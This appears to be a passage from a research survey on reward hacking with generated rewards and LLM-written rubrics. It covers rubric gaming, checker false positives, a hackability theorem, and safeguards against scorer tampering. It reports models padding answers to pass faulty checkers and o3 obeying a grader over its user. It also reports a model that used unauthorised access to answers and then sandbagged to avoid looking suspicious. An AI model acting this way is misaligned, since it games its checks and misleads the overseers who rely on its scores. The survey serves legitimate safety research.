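The judges made three kinds of error in similar numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

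A stronger judge didn't solve the problem shown in the last two rows of the table. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

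Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' criteria. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

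This explanation fits the data, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by training on a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each setting only once and didn't have people compare the answers. The largest drop was in conciseness, so the judges may have been reacting mainly to length. Some readers would prefer the fuller answer, but the loss of factual correctness in medical advice is harder to excuse.

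Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. Under the weaker judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward peaked only at or near the end. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But because it compares the model with its own answers written using the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

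### What false positives do to training

According to *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), a small set of generated tests for code can let faulty programs pass, and mistakes in the tests can make good programs fail. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a system in which a language model helps write tests for competition problems, and reports that tests better at catching subtle bugs can greatly improve the models trained on them.

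The most precise evidence about false positives comes from checkers that researchers wrote themselves. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features of a request that made an access-control program allow or block it. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features were responsible. The true reward was highest when the model named those features and no others.

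They then trained the model with deliberately faulty checkers. One tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize the model for naming irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when three had determined the decision. Its score on the faulty checker was 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

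Among the other faults, random errors weakened the learning signal without teaching the model a trick. A checker that looked only at whether the model had stated the right decision soon gave full marks to nearly every answer. Because GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, the model then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, because it still ranked the answers well. In ten more runs with the faulty checker that encouraged padding, the true score always ended lower than with the exact reward, but by varying amounts.

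*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) also used checkers written by people. Its puzzles describe a set of trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones go east. A loose checker tested only whether the model's output gave the right direction for each train, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passed. A strict checker renamed the trains first, so a list failed but a real rule still worked. The researchers trained two identical models, one with each checker. The gap between the scores from the two checkers opened partway through training and kept widening for the model trained with the loose checker, but stayed near zero for the other model.

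*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less damage. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 Python problems. One group of runs was rewarded using the benchmark's original human-written tests, about three per problem. The other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, with five seeds per group, the groups' success on new problems differed by only 0.20 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

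The original tests rewarded bad code. They inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and an audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training started. Two other small models gave similar results.

These findings are compatible because the loopholes differ. In the experiments with access control and trains, one trick gets past the checker on every task, so each success reinforces it. Zhang's wrong programs contained different mistakes on different problems, and all 55 in the largest category were distinct, so training had no common trick to reinforce. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

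Rubrics are probably more like the first case. Yang and colleagues note that generic criteria, such as being well organised, recur across many prompts. A model that learns a superficial way to satisfy one of these criteria earns points on every prompt that uses it.

### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric might be harder to game if it changes during training. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest change, ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step.

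The main model trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one scored the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

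Randomly ignoring about half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points and ended at about 53% instead of 46%. On medical questions, the gain was only about 2 points. Because random omission adds no information about what makes a good answer, it is a useful baseline for methods that rewrite rubrics, but neither of the next two studies compared its method with this baseline.

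Rezaei and colleagues started with rubrics written by people and had OpenAI's o3-mini add criteria during training. For each prompt, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. The final tests used only human-written rubrics.

| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Expert questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
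|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Model-written, fixed | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, with criteria drawn from single answers by the reference model | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, with criteria from comparisons during training | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The last method did best in every column, but the method in the fourth row came close on both sets of questions. In that method, o3-mini never saw the answers of the model in training, so it couldn't respond to new tricks. Most of the improvement over the human-written rubrics therefore seems to come from having more criteria.

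The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark. Training on fixed human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points but didn't improve the length-adjusted rate. Longer answers apparently account for most of that gain, as Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis would predict. Adding criteria during training raised the length-adjusted rate by 2.4 points, so its benefit didn't come only from longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure hacking directly.

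Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to catch reward hacking more directly in *CARE*. They used checklists that a language model had written for about 9,000 user requests, and had GPT-4.1 write a reference answer to each request. At every training step, a reviser model compares the highest-scoring new answer with the reference. If the new answer seems to have met a criterion by a trick, the reviser rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks a ban gets zero reward. Otherwise, the reviser looks for a real difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion. In one case, the model being trained had exploited a word with two meanings, and the reviser specified which one the user intended.

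With fixed rubrics, the trained model's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs. This comparison favours CARE somewhat, because the same reference answers had guided its revisions. But the win rate of CARE's model against a different opponent also rose, from 30% to 69% over the same steps.

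The experiments that removed parts of CARE are the best evidence on when revision works. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

| Training method | InfoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 81.2 | 2.65 | 2.0 |
| Repairs without reference answers | 77.4 | 2.57 | 4.4 |
| Repairs with reference answers | 82.9 | 2.91 | 5.3 |
| Repairs and sharper criteria, with reference answers | 83.9 | 3.15 | 10.7 |

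Without the reference answers, repairing the rubric was worse than leaving it alone on two of the three benchmarks. The reason may have been that the reviser judged hacking less accurately. In an audit, two leading models both agreed with its decisions about hacking 95.2% of the time when it had seen a reference answer, but only 65.3% of the time when it had not. A mistaken ban takes away the whole reward from a good answer. This resembles the false alarms in the grid-world puzzles, where a warning about hacking could lead Haiku to remove a useful bonus.

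Adding sharper criteria without making repairs wasn't enough either. That version improved quickly, peaked around step 200, and then declined.

Fan and Yoon's system revises the wording of criteria between stages of training, but keeps a revision only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgements on separate cases and preserves the original meaning. Models trained this way were 6 to 20 points more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, than models trained with an ordinary fixed judge. However, Fan and Yoon also changed how the judge awards points and added a separate reward for answers that contain the right facts, so revision may account for only part of that gain.

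Other systems revise rubrics throughout training. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu* adds negative criteria as it detects new forms of hacking. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers, and reports better benchmark results than with fixed rubrics. These approaches can be combined with that of *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs a rubric's defects before training starts so that the model has fewer loopholes to find.

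In theory, a model and its evaluator can also adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots, as Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking in large models. Revising the rubric makes progress harder to measure, too. CARE's training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, probably because the model was being graded on stricter versions of criteria it had seen before. Once the rubric changes, a rise or fall in reward is weak evidence about quality, so developers need a fixed outside test.

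### The model that writes the reward

A language model may also write worse rewards than a person would. Rezaei and colleagues had o3-mini write rubrics for prompts that already had human-written ones, and training on the human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. The scores on general and expert questions are biased towards the human-written rubrics, because people wrote the test rubrics by the same rules. Human-written rubrics also did better on AlpacaEval, but the two were practically equal after adjusting for length, so that advantage may come almost entirely from longer answers.

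Model-written rubrics may also lean further towards rewarding what an answer contains. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' generated rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench's physician-written ones, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6% and 22.5% respectively. The two collections cover different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Both put most of their weight on what an answer contains, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on HealthBench too.

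If related models write the rubric and grade the answers, they may also share mistakes, as LEARN-Opt's rewards and measures could. Zhang ran a small exploratory test of whether two leading models notice their own errors. Both were poor at recognising their own wrong programs among those that had passed the original tests. But even the best judge Zhang tried did far worse on these programs than on a weaker model's errors, so the bugs may have been harder to spot. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't make it more lenient. The test gives some reason to doubt models' judgements of strong models' work, but little evidence that models favour their own.

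When the model that writes the tests is also being trained, its own reward matters too. If it were rewarded whenever a correct program passed, it could get a perfect score by writing tests that every program passes. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains one model to write both programs and tests, instead aims for a high probability that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one, so tests that every program passes earn nothing. Calculating this measure requires knowing which programs are correct, and for medical advice or essays there is usually no record of which responses are correct.

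## Conditions under which a generated reward can still be gamed

The cases so far don't settle whether more refinement or a better language model could eventually produce a reward that no agent can game, but Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that such rewards are very rare. Unless a proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or scores them all equally, an agent can change its policy to do better on the proxy while doing worse on the goal. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a change, which depends on the score that guides the loop, the strength of the agent, the learning algorithm and who can access the scorer.

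### Almost every proxy is hackable

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. It is unhackable if it never does this, though it may still rank two policies as equal when one is better.

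Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which are worth twice as much. In the last row, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two 2.5 together. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as they aren't worth more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

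In the two safe rows, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable. With that row's values, a robot that cleans each room half the time earns 1.0 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time each and the kitchen 10% of the time, the proxy rises to 1.2 and the true reward falls to 1.3.

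This happens in other environments too, because expected return is a weighted sum. Let N(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J = Σ R(s, a) × N(s, a).

An agent can randomise to shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward function can be treated as a vector of its values R(s, a), with an angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. If both vectors are scaled to length 1 and the agent shifts the visit counts slightly in the direction of the proxy minus the true reward, the proxy return rises and the true return falls, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. This happens unless θ is zero, meaning the two rewards point the same way.

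The theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). A reward with a potential-based bonus is equivalent to the original. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still contain policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

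By this standard, nearly every reward in the earlier sections is hackable, including some good ones. Yuan and Huang's one-shot sliding reward scores perfect aim highest, but it is hackable because it can rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order. To make a reward unhackable, a refinement loop would have to make it rank all policies in the same order as the designer would.

The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for every reward there is another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and forms an unhackable pair with it. The cleaning robot that can't randomise has eight policies, and the first row of the table shows such a pair.

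A refinement loop also chooses from a finite set, the agents it has trained, so an imperfect fitness score F could be safe for choosing among them. But the exception for finite sets guarantees only that some such score exists, and the designer's F may not be one. The exception also doesn't cover each agent's training on its reward R, because during training the agent could move through an unlimited set of policies.

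The theorem also doesn't establish how often hacking occurs. The definition includes policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training would rarely find. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and recommend preventing hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

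### How choosing a winner rewards error

Let G be how well a trained agent achieves the intended goal, whether or not anyone can measure it. If F = G, choosing the agent with the highest F removes exploited rewards. The puzzles with keys and doors come close to this case. Even then, the loop can only pick the best of its candidates, and all of them may be bad.

More often, F = G + E, where E is error that may come from luck in a training run or a loophole in the score. Suppose G and E are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with the same standard deviation. The table shows how far the winner is ahead of an average candidate, in standard deviations of G. Its two rows cover one round of Eureka and a full search of five rounds.

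| Candidates | Winner's lead in F | Part due to the goal | Part due to error | Lead in G if G could be used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.43 |

Half of the winner's apparent lead is error in both rows. Selection still helps, and a larger search finds a better agent, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. In general, the error's share of the lead is

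σ_E² / (σ_G² + σ_E²),

where σ_E and σ_G are the spreads of the error and the goal. If the error varies half as much as the goal, its share is 20%, and if it varies twice as much, its share is 80%.

The calculation assumes that the 80 candidates are independent, but in Eureka's later rounds the language model rewrites earlier winners. If a winner scored well partly because of a loophole in F, the rewritten versions may exploit the same loophole.

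Heavy-tailed error, in which very large values are rare but not negligible, is more dangerous. As a simple stand-in, suppose that one candidate in 50 also finds a loophole that adds 10 to its score. The chance that at least one candidate finds it is 28% with 16 candidates and 80% with 80. A candidate that finds it almost always wins, however good or bad it is otherwise. Going from 16 to 80 candidates then doubles the winner's average lead in F, from about 4.6 to 9.2, but reduces its average lead in G from about 0.92 to 0.59. If the error is truly heavy-tailed and the goal is not, the winner of a very large search is hardly better than an average candidate.

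Nobody has measured the error distribution for generated rewards. Eureka's cabinet reward had an outlying score, which shows that extreme values occur, but that score may have reflected a real improvement.

The usual safeguard is to check the winner with a test that wasn't used to select it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends validating winners on held-out data. AlphaEvolve has much the same problem as Eureka, because it uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly to raise the program's score. In the example with normal error, the winner of 80 would lead by 3.43 on the original score but by only 1.72, on average, on a second score with independent error. If the second score had the same loophole, the lead would not drop. For DrEureka, the real track served as a held-out test and exposed a gait that the simulated score had favoured.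 However, if a designer keeps choosing rewards by their held-out results, those results become part of the selection too.

### Stronger agents and longer training

A reward may have a loophole that the current agent can't find. Pan and colleagues studied this in 2022 with nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as the network grew.

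In one traffic task, the proxy reward was average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from an on-ramp onto the highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, which raised average speed but left the people in that car stuck.

The results suggest that choosing the wrong quantity is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong weight, although nine proxies are too few to establish a rule. Four of the proxies gave the wrong weight to the right quantities, and the true reward fell with only one of them. Another four used a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed instead of commuting time, and the true reward fell with three. The true reward also fell with the ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road.

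Finer control can also make an agent stronger, as a larger network can. When a traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, it earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Because behaviour can change suddenly as an agent gets stronger, a steady trend in earlier tests is little evidence that a stronger agent won't game the reward.

More capable models don't always game rewards more. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid games that gave a visible reward and kept a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single rewarded square and received a visible reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, completed laps and received 24.07 and 48.42. GPT-5-mini's loop collected less visible reward than completing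 laps did, so its behaviour was partly a failure of planning. In another game, all the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, and GPT-5-mini's visible reward of 28.09 was about twice its hidden score of 13.39.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between visible and hidden reward. They think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one. Encouraging the models to explore more didn't solve the problem.

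Long training may also change what a language model responds to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

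| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This dependence makes mistakes in a generated rubric more harmful, because a model that works out what the grader rewards can act on a mistake without first finding it by trial and error. It isn't hacking by itself, since a model that follows a good grader behaves well. Training a model specifically to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, it raised the average shift towards what the grader rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage points.

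The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If so, using language models to write a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts could encourage reward-seeking, though no study covered here has tested this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the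 current guesswork.

For now, the practical safeguard is to test a reward with the strongest agent that will use it, for as long as it will train, while tracking an independent score and stopping if that score falls as the reward keeps rising. Pan and colleagues also proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and flagging unusual behaviour. This doesn't require knowing the true reward.

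### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

The discount factor, like the agent's strength, can change between the search for a reward and its later use. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty under different discount factors, the rankings hardly agreed. They call such rewards overfitted, a term usually used for a model that performs well only on the data used to build it.

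An agent's settings, such as its discount factor, can also determine whether it hacks. The circling agent in the DoorKey puzzle earned 0.02 per forward step, and in the tightest circle it moved forward on every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth about 0.1, far less than the reward of about 1 for stepping onto a neighbouring goal square. With 0.99, the two are worth about the same. With 0.999, circling for a full episode of 640 steps is worth about 4.7. A designer who tested this reward only at 0.9 would miss the problem.

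Eureka's search used one algorithm almost throughout, so its rewards could still be gamed under a different training setup. Anyone who wants to reuse a reward should first train agents with a second algorithm and another discount factor, and prefer a reward that does reasonably well in every setup to one that excels in only one. This multiplies the compute needed for training, but only the final candidates need the extra runs.

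### Correlation that breaks under optimisation

A generated reward can correlate with the goal under ordinary behaviour and still be gamed. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this correlation over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In their traffic example, the base policy's data contain practically no cases of a car stopping indefinitely on a ramp, because human drivers almost never do this. Training leads the agent to those rare states, where the correlation no longer holds.

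*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) counts a proxy reward as hackable only if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is looser than that of Skalse and colleagues, and it makes guarantees possible. The paper proves that the rewards produced by its repair method are not hackable in this sense, but they may still rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order.

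Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is (1 − 1.8)/0.8 = −1, so the true reward may have fallen. A given gain on the proxy is therefore less reliable the more behaviour has changed.

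The safeguard is to subtract a penalty for visiting unusual states. Many systems, including Yuan and Huang's, instead penalise unusual actions in each state, but small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, yet left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four environments, and a higher reward is better. In the tomato garden, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants appear watered from there.

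| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | True reward used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

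Training on the proxy alone was always worse than not training at all. The penalty on visits prevented this in all four environments, but it missed most of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, since each comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and someone without the true reward couldn't tell which strength was best.

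The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to, so it is less help with a humanoid that can't yet walk.

### A scorer within reach

A further risk arises when the model being scored can read or change the scorer's code. All the conditions above can arise even when it can do neither.

Højmark and colleagues give examples from late in o3's training, which they chose for clarity. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. In another, the model found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if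 anyone checks".

In these cases the model was doing the task rather than writing rewards for another agent. None of the studies of generated rewards described earlier reported a language model tampering with the fitness score. But a generated reward is a program, so it could in principle alter the score if it runs with access to the scorer. A language model that has read the scorer's code could also write a reward that exploits a quirk in that code.

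Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. Its guide also advises users to:

- reject programs that use commands for reaching the rest of the system
- confirm that nothing outside the editable section has changed
- run each program twice on the same input to check that the output is identical
- be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer

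Hiding the scorer prevents a model from finding a loophole by reading it, but the model can still find one by trial and error. In the calculation with 80 candidates, the model that wrote them had no access to F's formula, yet half of the winner's lead was error. Each round of feedback also reveals something about the score. A hidden scorer is therefore a useful addition to a held-out test but can't replace it.

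Hiding the scorer is harder when the same language model writes both the reward and the scorer, as in LEARN-Opt. The nearest equivalent would be to have a different model write the scorer and not show its code to the model that writes the reward.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main studies of generated rewards and rubrics. In most of them, hacking has to be inferred from something else.

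| Case | Fitness score or its substitute | Measure of hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Benchmark's task score | None | Matched or beat expert rewards on 83% of tasks, but 15 of 20 people preferred a slower humanoid refined with human comments |
| Yuan and Huang's robot arm | Task performance | Correlation between reward and success | On sliding, success rose from 14% to 64% and the correlation from 0.28 to 0.87 |
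| Key-and-door puzzles | Success at the puzzle | Average reward above 0.5 with success below 20% | On DoorKey, success rose from 58% to 98%, but better prompts and extra attempts explain much of the gain |
| RHyVE's cabinet task | Consecutive successes | None | Early rankings of rewards were uninformative |
| DrEureka | Closeness to 2 m/s in simulation | None, but tests on a real robot | The reward with the higher simulated score failed on the robot |
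| REvolve | People's choices between videos | None | New evaluators preferred its agents to those refined with a hand-written score |
| LEARN-Opt | Measures written by a language model | None | The best run beat Eureka's on three of five tasks, but average runs did worse than the default rewards |
| CARD | Success or failure of recorded attempts | None, but a check that successes earn more than failures | Matched or beat other generated rewards on all 12 tasks |
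| Mahmoud and colleagues' fixed rubrics | Training judge's grades | Share of new credits that a panel rejected | On medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge and stayed at 15–21% with a strong one |
| CARE's revised rubrics | Grades on rubrics revised against reference answers | Reviser's own decisions, audited by two models | Repairs helped with reference answers and lowered two of three benchmark scores without them |
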